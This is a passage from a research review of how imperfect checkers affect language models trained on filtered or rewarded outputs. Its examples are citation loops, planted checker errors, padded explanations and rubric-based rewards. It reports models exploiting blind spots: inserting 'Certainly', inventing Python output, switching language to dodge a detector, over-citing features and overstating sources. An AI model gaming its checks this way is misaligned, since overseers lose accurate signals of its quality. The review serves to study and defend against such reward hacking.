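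With one unknown, if the model's average is below the checker's belief, the checker rejects more of the low values than of the high ones, so the average of the accepted values is closer to the belief. The average stops moving only when the checker rejects equally from both sides, which happens when the average equals the belief. A stricter checker moves the average to the belief faster, but a looser one also moves it there. With a standard deviation of 1, a checker that accepts values within 1 of its belief leaves at most 29 percent of the distance after each round, and one that accepts values within 2 leaves at most 77 percent.

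Suppose the true value is 0 and the checker's estimate of it is 0.2. The model starts at −1 and moves halfway to that estimate each round.

| Round | Model's estimate | Distance from the belief | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −1 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.075 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.1625 | 0.0375 | 0.1625 |

The error falls by 95 percent in three rounds and then rises toward 0.2. The distance from the belief falls in every round, so the pass rate would keep rising even while the model gets worse.

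The error does not always rise again. A model that starts at 1 has errors of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 in the first three rounds and levels off at 0.2, because the checker's belief lies between the model's starting point and the truth. A model that starts at 0.1, already more accurate than the checker, gets worse from the first round. In all three cases the final error is 0.2. If this theory applied to citation, the checker's errors would build up in the model over the rounds, but only until the model was as biased as the checker.

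This limit exists only because the checker rejects values on both sides. Yi and colleagues also prove that if a checker accepts everything below some cutoff and rejects everything above it, the estimate falls without bound. TRUE may be similarly one-sided about wording, because a sentence can fail for straying too far from its source but shouldn't fail for staying too close. If so, repeated filtering would push the wording closer to the source until the sentences were copies.

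### Tests with real models

In simulated regression, the estimate moved over 60 rounds to the value that a biased checker treated as correct, and it moved faster when the checker was stricter.

Yi and colleagues then trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset with 60,000 training images. The checker was a classifier trained to tell real digits from generated ones. Each round kept the 10 percent of images that looked most real for each digit. Selecting within each digit kept the easiest ones to generate from crowding out the rest. Quality was measured with FID, a distance between the generated and real images, where lower is better. After 40 rounds with the best checker, the FID was 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Without a checker, the images degraded severely. With checkers trained on fewer real images, quality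 plateaued early or declined.

A second measure, the negative ELBO, estimates how well the generator accounts for real test images. It improved for 10 to 15 rounds and then worsened, while FID kept improving. After 50 rounds, the negative ELBO was about 111, compared with 92 for the generator trained on all the real images. Yi and colleagues attribute the difference between the two measures to the checker, which selects for realistic-looking images and does nothing to preserve variety. Drift in a citation loop would look much like this, with the quality that the checker selects for rising while another falls.

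In their language experiment, a model with 135 million parameters wrote summaries of news articles from the XSUM dataset and trained on the best 12.5 percent in each of 15 rounds. The model's score rose at first and then leveled off, while a model trained without selection stayed near its starting score. The checker was an oracle, meaning that it had access to the correct answers. It ranked the summaries by how many words they shared with ones written by people, and the researchers used the same measure to evaluate the model. The result supports filtering with a good checker, but the experiment does not test bias and provides little evidence about flawed checkers.

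How good does a checker have to be? Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, derived a threshold for a task with two possible labels and unlimited synthetic data:

$$p_\star=\frac{1}{1+\psi/\varphi}$$

The checker accepts a share φ of correct labels and a share ψ of wrong labels. The threshold p⋆ is the generator error rate at which exactly half of the accepted labels are wrong. A model trained on the accepted data becomes perfectly accurate if the generator's error rate is below p⋆, and learns the opposite of the truth if the rate is above p⋆.

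By this formula, TRUE looks more than adequate, but the theory assumes that every wrong label has the same chance of acceptance. On the ExpertQA part of *AttributionBench*, where TRUE did worst, it accepted 45 percent of the supported statements and 36 percent of the unsupported ones, which gives a threshold of 56 percent. On the Reddit answers, the threshold is 97 percent. When wrong labels are all equally likely to be accepted, correct labels can outnumber them throughout the data. But if a checker consistently accepts one kind of error, the wrong examples of that kind can outnumber the right ones even when they are a small share of the data.

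Feng and colleagues tested the formula on a model that computes eigenvalues, numbers that characterize a matrix. Their generator learned from 200,000 examples. A new model trained on 10 million of its unfiltered answers did worse than the generator, but filtering with a perfect checker nearly doubled the accuracy. The new model began to beat the generator at a threshold of about 0.65, which a checker reaches if it accepts all the correct answers and 54 percent of the wrong ones. The wrong answers it accepted were again chosen at random.

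Their experiment with news summaries shows that a more capable model is not necessarily a better checker. Llama 3 wrote better summaries than Llama 2, but when it selected among Llama 2's summaries, the results were about as good as with random selection. Selecting the summaries to which Llama 2 itself gave the highest probability worked better. Feng and colleagues suggest that Llama 2's choices favored examples that are easy to learn. Replacing TRUE with a stronger language model therefore might not improve a citation loop, and it would be worth measuring φ and ψ on the loop's own output first.

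### Loss of variety

A filter can also reduce variety without letting in any errors. Ferbach and colleagues study a selection rule for image generators that matches the one for citations. They prove that if the model trains only on selected images, repeated selection raises the average score to the highest level the first model could reach and reduces the variance of the scores to zero. Only the first model's top-scoring images remain, in their original proportions, so variety survives only among images tied for the top score.

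In one experiment, researchers selected images by how confident a classifier was about what each one showed. This score was not designed to favor any of the ten classes, such as airplanes, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and their shares of the images became increasingly unequal over the rounds. Mixing in two real images for every generated one kept the shares about equal, while the average score still rose.

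Ferbach and colleagues prove that such mixing limits how far the model moves from the original data, but their proof requires selected outputs to make up less than 1/*K* of the training set when the filter picks one of *K* candidates each time. With ten candidates, that is less than 10 percent. Larger shares may also be safe, as they were in the image experiment, but the theorem does not cover them. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), adding a limited amount of real data did not protect an image generator when attackers deliberately skewed the selection. This is a worst case for citation checkers, whose errors are not deliberate.

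In *Escaping Collapse*, Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025) studied a loop with a perfect checker but mostly poor outside help. Their method keeps the model's correct answers and sends the questions the model got wrong to an outside source, such as human annotators, whose answers go into the training data unchecked. If at least some fixed share of these outside answers is correct, the model eventually answers nearly every question correctly. With a share of 10 percent, the theorem guarantees 95 percent accuracy after 58 rounds, assuming that the model can fit its training data perfectly.

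They tried this on a 2-billion-parameter model, using the original version of the same model as the outside source. Test accuracy on grade-school mathematics started at 21.9 percent. After five rounds, it was 15.3 percent without a filter, 37.1 percent with a filter alone, and 44.6 percent with both a filter and the outside answers.

On the Python training problems, filtering alone raised the model's success rate on a single attempt from 22.7 to 62.6 percent, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts stayed at about 69 percent. The model had become more reliable at problems it could already solve, without solving a wider range. With the outside answers, the share solved at least once in 32 attempts rose to 84 percent. In mathematics, filtering alone widened the range somewhat, raising the share solved at least once in eight attempts from 63 to 73 percent.

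Citation lacks the exact check that this method needs, and Amin and colleagues leave imperfect filters to future work.

### Results from 2026

The newest theory shows that a stricter filter can give worse results even if it makes no mistakes. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) studies a checker that knows the true answer and accepts any generated value within a set distance of it. Reducing that distance makes the accepted answers more accurate, but leaves fewer of them and changes which questions they come from. If training updates only some of the model's parameters, the error can fall at first and then rise as the distance shrinks.

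The analysis also explains why a loop may stop learning. If the model's answers vary little compared with its errors, the checker mostly accepts answers to questions that the model already handles well. More varied answers can then help, up to a point. This suggests that a citation loop needs to sample varied answers as well as filter them. The theory assumes an exact checker, so it does not address checker bias.

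*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks of models that train on each other's output. A model collapses only if some of its data can be traced back to an unstable source, so purely synthetic data can be safe. A checker that never changes, like TRUE, has a steady influence on the loop, but it also keeps making the same errors.

*CasualSynth* (2026) comes closer to measuring a checker's bias in a loop. It uses an entailment model to check generated data and returns rejected samples for up to ten revisions. People reviewed 500 samples to find the "hallucination reinforcement rate", the share of accepted samples that contained a factual error even though the checker had rated them as entailed. This is the right quantity to track in a citation loop, but the paper measures it only for the final revision, and its loop revises data instead of retraining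 a model.

Yi and colleagues confirmed the theory of biased checkers in simulations and partly with images. Research on model collapse does not seem to have tested it on a language model trained for many rounds with a checker of known bias.

### From regression to citation

In a citation loop, the closest equivalent of the checker's belief is the standard of support that TRUE applies in practice. This standard is unwritten, but TRUE's verdicts on ExpertQA suggest that it may favor close restatements of a single passage. A model that moved toward such restatements would make fewer mistakes at first, because a poorly trained model often cites passages unrelated to its statements. Later it would also stop writing good sentences that TRUE accepts less readily.

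Suppose one passage reports that cycling lowers cholesterol and another finds no such effect in older people. A good answer might say that the evidence is mixed and cite both. Neither passage contains that judgment, so the sentence is risky under a rule that discards the whole answer if one statement fails. Two sentences that each restate one passage are safer, and so is an answer that leaves out the second study. A model that had lost variety would mostly restate single passages. Its citations could all be correct, but readers would have to compare the studies themselves. START's completeness score rewards an answer for covering more claims but not for relating them to each other.

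The analogy is limited because Yi and colleagues assume that there is one true answer and that the model's distance from it is a single number. They acknowledge that language may have no single true model. A question can have many good cited answers, and a checker can be right about irrelevant passages but wrong about dropped hedges, so a single number cannot describe the checker's effect on the model.

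The regression model also cannot learn to avoid rejection, because it generates data with the same spread in every round. Even when its average matches the checker's belief, a checker that accepts values within one standard deviation still rejects 32 percent of them. These continued rejections pull the model all the way to the belief. A language model, however, can stop writing most of what the checker rejects. START's pass rate had reached 95.9 percent by the third round, so the pass-or-fail filter had little left to remove. The theory therefore probably overstates how far such a filter would move a citation model in later rounds. START's ranking and preference pairs would still have an effect, because they also choose among answers that pass.

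Finally, the theory assumes that the checker's range includes the truth. That assumption fails for good answers that TRUE consistently rejects, such as those that rely on a fact every expert knows. The loop would remove these answers even if TRUE never wrongly accepted an answer.

Most of the improvement in START's citation scores came in round 1, which fits the theory's first prediction. But an unbiased checker would produce the same pattern, because training changes the model less as it approaches any fixed target. The two cases differ only in where the model ends up, which cannot be determined from TRUE's own scores.

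The best-supported safeguard in this research is to keep some real data in every round. For citation, that would mean including answers whose citations people had checked, which is the work the loop is supposed to avoid. Amin and colleagues' results suggest that a small number of these answers could help a lot if people concentrated on questions for which the model rarely produces an acceptable answer.

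## Are a checker's systematic errors worse than its random ones?

Research on reinforcement learning comes closer to testing what a biased checker does to a language model. Several groups have trained language models against checkers whose errors they planted or could measure exactly. Random errors mostly slowed learning. Some systematic errors ruined learning while others did little harm, and the checker's overall error rate did not predict which errors would ruin it.

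A checker's error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right. It is systematic if the probability also depends on something else about the question or the answer, such as the format or a particular word. A model can learn to trigger or avoid a systematic error, but not a random one.

In these experiments, the model writes a group of answers to each question and the checker scores them. Training then makes the better answers in the group more probable and the worse ones less probable, in proportion to each answer's advantage:

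$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here r_i is the score of answer *i*, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's scores. If every answer in a group gets the same score, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that question. The updated model then generates the next group, and one run repeats this cycle hundreds of times.

### The case for tolerating random errors

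The theory of Rad and colleagues predicts that a checker's random errors can slow training without lowering final accuracy. For example, if a checker accepts 80 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones, at random, then J, the difference between the two rates, is 0.5. Training then needs roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect checker to reach the same final accuracy.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured how much random error training tolerates. They trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three tests each. With a set probability, they changed every pass to a failure and every failure to a pass for all 16 answers to a problem. They then scored the model on 90 other problems with the correct test results.

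| Probability of reversal | Score late in training |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.890 |
| 10% | 0.884 |
| 20% | 0.884 |
| 30% | 0.870 |
| 40% | 0.806 |
| 50% | 0.355 |

With up to 20 percent of groups reversed, the model lost less than a point, although the margin of error allows for a loss of almost three. Reversing a whole group's results turns each advantage A into −A. If this happens with probability *p*, the average advantage is (1 − 2*p*)A, so at 20 percent it keeps its sign and 60 percent of its size.

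Random errors in single answers seemed to do more harm than errors affecting whole groups of answers, probably because they can change which answer in a group looks best. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the results for 10 percent of individual answers, the final score was 0.863. It was 0.883 when they reversed results for whole groups, and 0.884 without errors. The 0.863 score comes from only two runs.

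*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of checker errors and reports similar tolerance elsewhere, with exceptions. In one study, reversing the scores for 40 percent of questions lowered a Qwen model's final accuracy on a mathematics test only from 75.9 to 72.0 percent. But a Llama model collapsed when 30 percent were reversed, where J is still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

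Some of the apparent tolerance may come from what the models knew before training. In another study in the review, completely random scores raised a Qwen model's accuracy on the same mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct scores. Of the 46 studies in the review that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model.

The main limitation of Plesner and colleagues' experiment for citation is that they drew new random errors every time a problem came up. The model met each problem about 33 times, so at a 20 percent error rate it received the correct verdict about 26 times. A checker with a blind spot would give the same wrong verdict all 33 times. The researchers note that their random errors do not represent such persistent ones.

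Another experiment replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether the code would pass. These models' errors are presumably systematic. With a 30-billion-parameter checker, the final score was 0.869. With a 4-billion-parameter checker, the score peaked early at 0.704 and fell to 0.652. Each result comes from a single run. The smaller checker was also less accurate, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the errors' pattern from the effect of their number.

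### Planted errors in arithmetic

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two models for 500 steps on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can always check correctly. They controlled the pattern of errors by adding one kind at a time to this perfect checker. The table shows the share of new problems that each model then solved on a single attempt.

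| Planted error | Qwen3 1.7B | OLMo3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects half of the right answers, at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts half of the wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10 percent of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
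| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| *Before training* | 20.6% | 16.2% |

Systematic false rejections mostly delayed learning, because the models found ways to avoid them. They stopped using the formatting mark that triggered the rejections and then improved as usual. Even a checker that rejected every right answer written in English only delayed them. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive English words that confused the language detector. A citation model that copies its sources because the checker rejects rewording would be adapting in the same way. OLMo lost more from random false rejections than from the systematic ones in the table.

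When the checker accepted near-misses, both models improved but stopped well short of their potential. By about step 50, almost all the remaining wrong answers were near enough to pass, so the blind-spot rate was close to 100 percent. Nearly every answer in a group then had the same score, so the advantages vanished and learning stalled.

The two keywords had different effects because models approached the arithmetic differently with each one. Models rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start and then did mostly correct arithmetic, while those rewarded for "python" wrote Python-like code and made up its output.

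### Why the error rate did not predict the outcome

A blind-spot rate measured before training is a poor guide to the outcome, because training changes which errors the model makes. J was no better a guide. The checkers with planted false acceptances never rejected a right answer, so their J could not fall below zero. The theory therefore predicts that the model will at worst learn nothing, but with "python", Qwen's accuracy fell from 20.6 to 0.6 percent.

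The selection rule for filtering suggests an explanation if we apply it to methods instead of to right and wrong answers. Early in training, step-by-step arithmetic gets the right answer about 20 percent of the time, while made-up Python passes every time, so its acceptance rate is five times higher. Once made-up Python dominates, every answer passes and nothing rewards correct arithmetic.

Results with less consistent errors fit this explanation. When Egashira and colleagues made the checker accept wrong answers containing "python" only 80 percent of the time, the models no longer collapsed completely. At 50 percent, they did not exploit the error at all, presumably because ordinary arithmetic soon passed more often than wrong answers containing the word.

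Egashira and colleagues explain the outcomes with two quantities. One is how often the trigger appears before training. The other is its *conditional advantage*, the average advantage that answers containing the trigger would have under a perfect checker:

$$C(t)=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i\in S_t}A_i^{*}$$

S_t is the set of answers that contain trigger *t*, and A* is the advantage computed from correct scores. C is positive if answers with the trigger tend to be better than other answers to the same question. The researchers tested this with 51 training runs, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four of them show the pattern:

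| Phrase that the checker rewards | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |

Answers containing "reason step by" or "let me verify" were about equally bad on average. But "reason step by" was common enough to spread, and the model eventually repeated the prompt instead of answering. "Let me verify" was rarer and disappeared as the model improved. Phrases associated with good answers also spread, but they led to a plateau instead of a collapse.

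A checker with fewer errors can do more damage. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near-misses the checker accepted, so that it accepted only those above the right answer or only those below it. This lowered the initial blind-spot rate, but the models ended up less accurate, especially OLMo. A one-sided tolerance probably leads the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

The outcome also depends on the model. A Qwen model already trained to follow instructions never wrote "python" during training, so the error that ruined the other models did not affect it. But it did worse when the checker accepted near-misses. Its accuracy collapsed unless the tolerance was as small as 0.01 percent, probably because it could already produce nearly correct answers.

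### Padding the reasons for a decision

The closest experiment to citation uses reasons instead of passages. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) trained models to explain the decisions of access-control policies, rules that allow or block an action by an AI agent. Each decision depends on ten features, such as the user's role and the kind of data involved. These features have only 124,416 combinations, so a program can find every minimal sufficient reason. A minimal sufficient reason is a set of features that settles the decision whatever the other features are, but no longer does if any feature is removed from the set.

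The model explains a decision in a few sentences, and a program lists the features it cites. Precision is the share of those features that belong to some minimal sufficient reason. Recall is the largest share of any one minimal sufficient reason that the explanation covers. The true score, called faithfulness, is the harmonic mean of the two, with deductions for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision.

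Arunkumar and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B for 150 steps against several flawed checkers. The sufficiency checker tests only whether the cited features determine the decision, so it does not penalize citing irrelevant ones. It scored the trained model at 0.940 on unseen policies, while true faithfulness fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5, and in a second run from 5.1 to 8.6.

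One explanation from late in training cited eight features, but only three mattered. Its recall was 1 and its precision 3/8, for a faithfulness of 0.55, yet the sufficiency checker gave it a perfect score. The explanations did not get longer, so tracking their length would not have revealed the padding.

The researchers also audited each checker before training, using explanations whose faithfulness was known. *Selection error* is the probability that the checker gives the higher score to the worse of two explanations, with ties counting as half. It is 0 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one. A checker is *optimistic* if its scores are above the true scores on average, and *pessimistic* if they are below. Ranking matters more here than the overall level of the scores, because adding the same amount to every score in a group leaves the advantages unchanged.

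| Checker | Selection error | Average score minus true score | Final faithfulness, by run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Uses a policy with one rule missing | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model lists the cited features | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |
| Misreads 15% of features at random | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Recall without precision | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
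| Sufficiency | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks only the stated decision | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |

The checkers with low selection error did little or no harm. The one that checked only the stated decision gave every explanation in a group the same score in 137 of 150 steps, so the model had almost nothing to learn from.

Random errors did about as much damage in these runs as the sufficiency checker. The 15 percent rate is higher than it sounds, because with ten features it changes about 80 percent of explanations (1 − 0.85¹⁰). Arunkumar and colleagues still conclude that optimistic checkers are worse, based on a fitted relationship:

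$$\text{damage}\approx\beta\,s\,u$$

Damage is the loss of faithfulness compared with exact scoring, *s* is the selection error, and *u* is the share of training steps in which the scores within a group differed. The fitted β is 1.81 for optimistic checkers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones, a ratio of 2.3. The difference comes partly from *u*, because the sufficiency checker did its damage in 55 to 66 percent of the steps, while the random errors could do theirs in all of them.

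The difference between systematic and random errors was clearer in a second implementation. In two runs with the same set-up, the sufficiency checker's systematic errors lowered performance by 0.083 and 0.093, while randomly misreading 15 percent of features lowered it by 0.018 and 0.012. Each estimate has a standard error of almost 0.03, so the comparison suggests that systematic errors are worse but doesn't settle the question.

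The padding itself replicated well. In all ten comparisons with the new implementation, the model cited more features under the sufficiency checker than under exact scoring, and faithfulness was lower. The drop in faithfulness exceeded two standard errors in seven of the ten. The checker that measured recall without precision lowered faithfulness even more, by 0.122.

The size of the effect did not replicate. The sufficiency checker caused a drop of 0.218 in the original runs and of between 0.017 and 0.096 in the new ones. The researchers ruled out three technical explanations, including the numerical precision of the model's weights, and the difference remains unexplained. No model had more than 4 billion parameters. Training on real public policies showed no clear damage, apparently because the task was so easy that there was little to learn.

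An overall score can also hide padding. On real policies it had not trained on, the padded model cited nearly everything relevant (recall 0.965), but its precision was only 0.702. Its F1 was still the highest of the six models compared, though the differences were within the margin of error. Citation F1 could hide over-citation in the same way.

The language-model checker, Claude Haiku, scored explanations well above their true value at the start of training, so Arunkumar and colleagues expected it to fail. But it ranked the explanations almost correctly, and the model trained on its scores did as well as under exact scoring. This was a single run, and Haiku's task was easier than judging whether a passage supports a reworded sentence, because Haiku only had to list the features that the text cited and a program did the rest.

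The proposed remedy for padding is to add a precision term. The runs test this fairly directly, because the exact checker differs from the recall checker only in including precision. Average faithfulness was 0.871 with the exact checker and 0.692 with the recall checker.

### Analogies with citation errors

None of these models cited passages, so the comparisons with citation are analogies. Padding resembles over-citation. START's attributability score tests whether the cited passages give sufficient support, and the reward has no term for irrelevant citations. Even so, citation precision, measured with TRUE, improved on ASQA and ELI5 in START's third round, so the loop does not appear to have padded its citations there. Extra citations may have brought little benefit once most answers passed without them.

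A precision term helps only if it tests each citation separately. *DR Tulu* (2025), which describes the training of a deep-research system, rewards relevance as well as support, and *DEEPRUBRIC* adapts its method. But the checker judges all the passages cited for a claim together, so an irrelevant passage may go unpenalized if it is cited alongside a relevant one. ALCE's precision measure, which tests citations one at a time, comes closer to fixing this, as does the penalty for irrelevant citations in *To Answer or to Abstain*.

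Accepting near-misses is like accepting partial support. If a checker gives full marks to a partially supported statement, the model gains nothing by removing the unsupported part or finding support for it. *DR Tulu* gives half credit for partial support and takes the harmonic mean of support and relevance, so a partially supported claim with full marks for relevance scores 0.67. That is generous, but complete support still earns more.

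Paraphrase laundering is more like the one-sided near-misses. A statement weaker than its source is still fully supported, so a checker that tolerates small departures wrongly accepts only statements that overstate their sources. If the analogy holds, a model would learn to overstate its sources consistently, even if the checker's blind-spot rate were low at first.

Topical overlap is closer to the keyword "Certainly". Claims that use a passage's vocabulary are usually supported by it, so the conditional advantage of overlap is probably positive. Rewarding overlap would then be more likely to stall improvement than to reverse it.

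The analogies probably exaggerate the danger, because the planted errors that did the most damage worked every time. On *AttributionBench*, TRUE accepted between 2 and 36 percent of unsupported statements, depending on the dataset. But these are averages, and a particular kind of overstatement could pass much more often.

Systematic errors that occur naturally can also be harmless. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies training on programming problems whose tests are too weak to catch some wrong programs. The share of false acceptances did not grow in any of three model families, and in one it shrank. Doubling the training length did not change this result. Gupta and Joshi report that the weak tests inflated the training score by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2.

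Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the model can find and reproduce the error. The weak tests were concentrated in particular problems, so the model could not learn a general habit from them. But dropping a hedge or adding a citation works for almost any question. A passage that happens to mislead the checker gives the model much less to generalize from.

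*Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), an audit of checkers for mathematics, notes that methods that correct training for random errors need only the error rates, while dealing with systematic errors requires knowing what kind of answer triggers them.

### Hundreds of steps and three rounds

A citation loop gives a model far fewer chances to respond to its checker than Egashira and colleagues' models had. Those models wrote new answers 500 times, each time after an update based on the latest scores. START samples three times, and only the second and third samples come from a model that has trained on TRUE's verdicts. Each round includes much more training than one step of reinforcement learning, but the checker doesn't score a new habit until the next round.

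We can calculate how far START's filter could have spread such a habit. Under the selection rule, a habit's share grows by its acceptance rate divided by the pass rate, and the acceptance rate cannot exceed 100 percent. START's pass rates were 42.5, 90.2 and 95.9 percent, so over three rounds the share could have grown by a factor of at most

$$\frac{1}{0.425\times0.902\times0.959}\approx2.7$$

A habit found in 5 percent of the answers could therefore have reached about 14 percent. Most of that growth would have come in the first round, when the filter rejected more than half of the answers.

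This limit applies only to the pass-or-fail filter. START's ranking and preference pairs can favor a habit more strongly, and the preference stage is more like reinforcement learning because it uses rejected answers.

The two methods also differ once nearly everything passes. In reinforcement learning with pass-or-fail scores, the model stops learning when all the scores are equal, as it did with near-misses. A filter that accepts everything still sends the answers on for fine-tuning, so the model keeps training on its own output, including any errors the checker accepts.

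## Do models learn to exploit a checker's blind spots as training goes on?

As training goes on, a model can exploit its checker more by repeating accepted errors more often or by making new kinds of error that the checker accepts. Exploiting an error here means only gaining reward from it and does not imply intent. In the experiments with planted errors, the researchers chose the checker's blind spots. Other researchers have trained models against ordinary checkers with their existing blind spots, and compared the checkers' verdicts with a better standard during training.

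### False credit from a weak checker

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, to answer medical and scientific questions. Each question came with a rubric, a weighted list of criteria for a good answer. A criterion might require the answer to state that cycling lowers blood pressure and improves sleep. A checker marks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is those criteria's share of the total weight.

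In both medicine and science, one training run used a weak checker, GPT-4o mini, and another used a strong one, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, a panel of three newer models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) applied the same criteria to the model's answers to 300 test questions. The panel had no influence on training. On the untrained model's answers, the weak checker agreed with the panel's majority on 83 percent of medical criteria and 76 percent of scientific ones. The strong checker agreed on 92 percent in each subject.

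The *exploitation rate* is the share of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects:

$$\text{exploitation rate}=\frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

The sums run over every criterion for every test question, and *w* is a criterion's weight. N is 1 if the training checker credits the criterion now but did not 25 steps earlier, and 0 otherwise. J is 1 if all three panel members reject the criterion, and 0 otherwise. Counting only new credits separates the recent effects of training from what the model could already do.

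With the weak checker, the exploitation rate rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With the strong checker, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent in medicine and between 19 and 28 percent in science, with no upward trend. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-checker medical run with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate again started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 percentage points, so the growth was not limited to a small model.

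The rate of false credits can rise even when their number stays the same. Suppose the checker newly credits 100 criteria early in training, 39 of them falsely, and 60 criteria later, again 39 of them falsely. The rate rises from 39 to 65 percent only because the model has fewer real improvements left to make. But in this experiment the number of false credits also grew, and the weak checker's scores kept rising after the panel's had stopped. In medicine, the panel's average score rose from 0.25 before training to 0.38, then fell to 0.36.

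Even at a flat rate, some false credit could accumulate. With the strong checker, roughly a fifth of the new credits were false throughout.

On HealthBench, a separate medical test with criteria written by physicians, the model trained with the weak checker improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. Exploiting the checker therefore lost the model about a fifth of its gain, though it still scored higher than before training. The model trained with the strong checker finished at 0.316.

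The panel also makes mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the checkers' verdicts with those of medical and scientific experts, using an F1 score averaged over met and unmet criteria. The panel members scored between 79 and 81, the strong checker scored 80, and the weak checker scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. Since the strong checker matched the experts about as well as the panel did, some of its apparent false credits may be the panel's errors. Each of the four main runs also used only one random seed, so the exact figures could change with another.

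Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning signal that needs no second checker, the *self-internalization gap*. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers measure how probable it finds those answers with and without the rubric:

$$\Delta=\text{average of}\ \big[\log p(\text{answer}\mid\text{question})-\log p(\text{answer}\mid\text{question, rubric})\big]$$

They divide each log-probability by the answer's length in tokens. The gap is normally negative, and it moves toward zero as the model learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. The signal is useful because a model writes much better answers when given the rubric. In medicine, the panel scored the untrained model 0.75 with the rubric and 0.25 without it.

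In all four runs, the gap was closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The weak checker's scores peaked at or near the end of training, so they gave no reason to stop earlier. No one has tested a citation version, which would need instructions that reliably make the model cite better.

### The errors behind the false credit

The four runs produced 53,447 false credits. GPT-5.4 described why the checker was wrong in each case, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into six types. Most of these types have a close parallel in citation.

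| Why the checker gave credit | Share | Closest citation error |
|---|---|---|
| The answer met only one part of a compound criterion | 32.9% | Partial support |
| The answer was on the right topic but lacked the specific claim | 21.1% | Topical overlap |
| The checker inferred a claim that the answer never stated | 17.9% | Paraphrase laundering |
| The main claim was there, but a required reason, contrast or qualifier was missing | 16.6% | Partial support |
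| The answer gave a related but different concept | 8.3% | Paraphrase laundering |
| The answer listed too few items | 3.1% | Partial support |

By this matching, more than half of the false credits resemble partial support. The checker's mistake is similar in both settings, but the model can benefit from it in different ways. Under a rubric, the model writes text to meet a fixed criterion and can gain by leaving things out, whereas with citations it writes a claim about a fixed passage and can gain by claiming too much.

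The mix of error types barely changed during training. It was also nearly the same for both checkers, although the weak one gave about seven times as many false credits. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that training produces more of the same errors, and that these reflect general weaknesses in checking against a rubric.

That conclusion holds only for the six broad types. A model could learn one stock phrase that satisfies many criteria without changing the mix of types. The similarity between the two checkers could also come partly from the criteria, many of which combine several requirements, or from the tendencies of the models that did the sorting.

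A better checker cannot make up for qualities that the rubric omits. In the medical run with the strong checker, the panel models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of questions when they used the rubric. Without it, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4 percent. About 90 percent of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including something, and only about 9 percent rewarded them for being correct or avoiding something. The answers grew to almost three times their original length. On a seven-point scale, their completeness rose by 1.07 points while their factual correctness fell by 0.85.

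START's completeness score is similarly one-sided, because it does not penalize extra material.

### A new trick after 450 steps

In mathematics, one model did find a new kind of exploit. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the one behind START) trained Qwen2.5-7B on problems with an answer key. A rule-based program compared each final answer with the key. Because the program misses right answers written in unusual forms, a language model rechecked the answers it rejected. With an off-the-shelf 1.5-billion-parameter model as the second checker, the trained model's average accuracy reached 57.3 percent, compared with 55.0 percent with the program alone.

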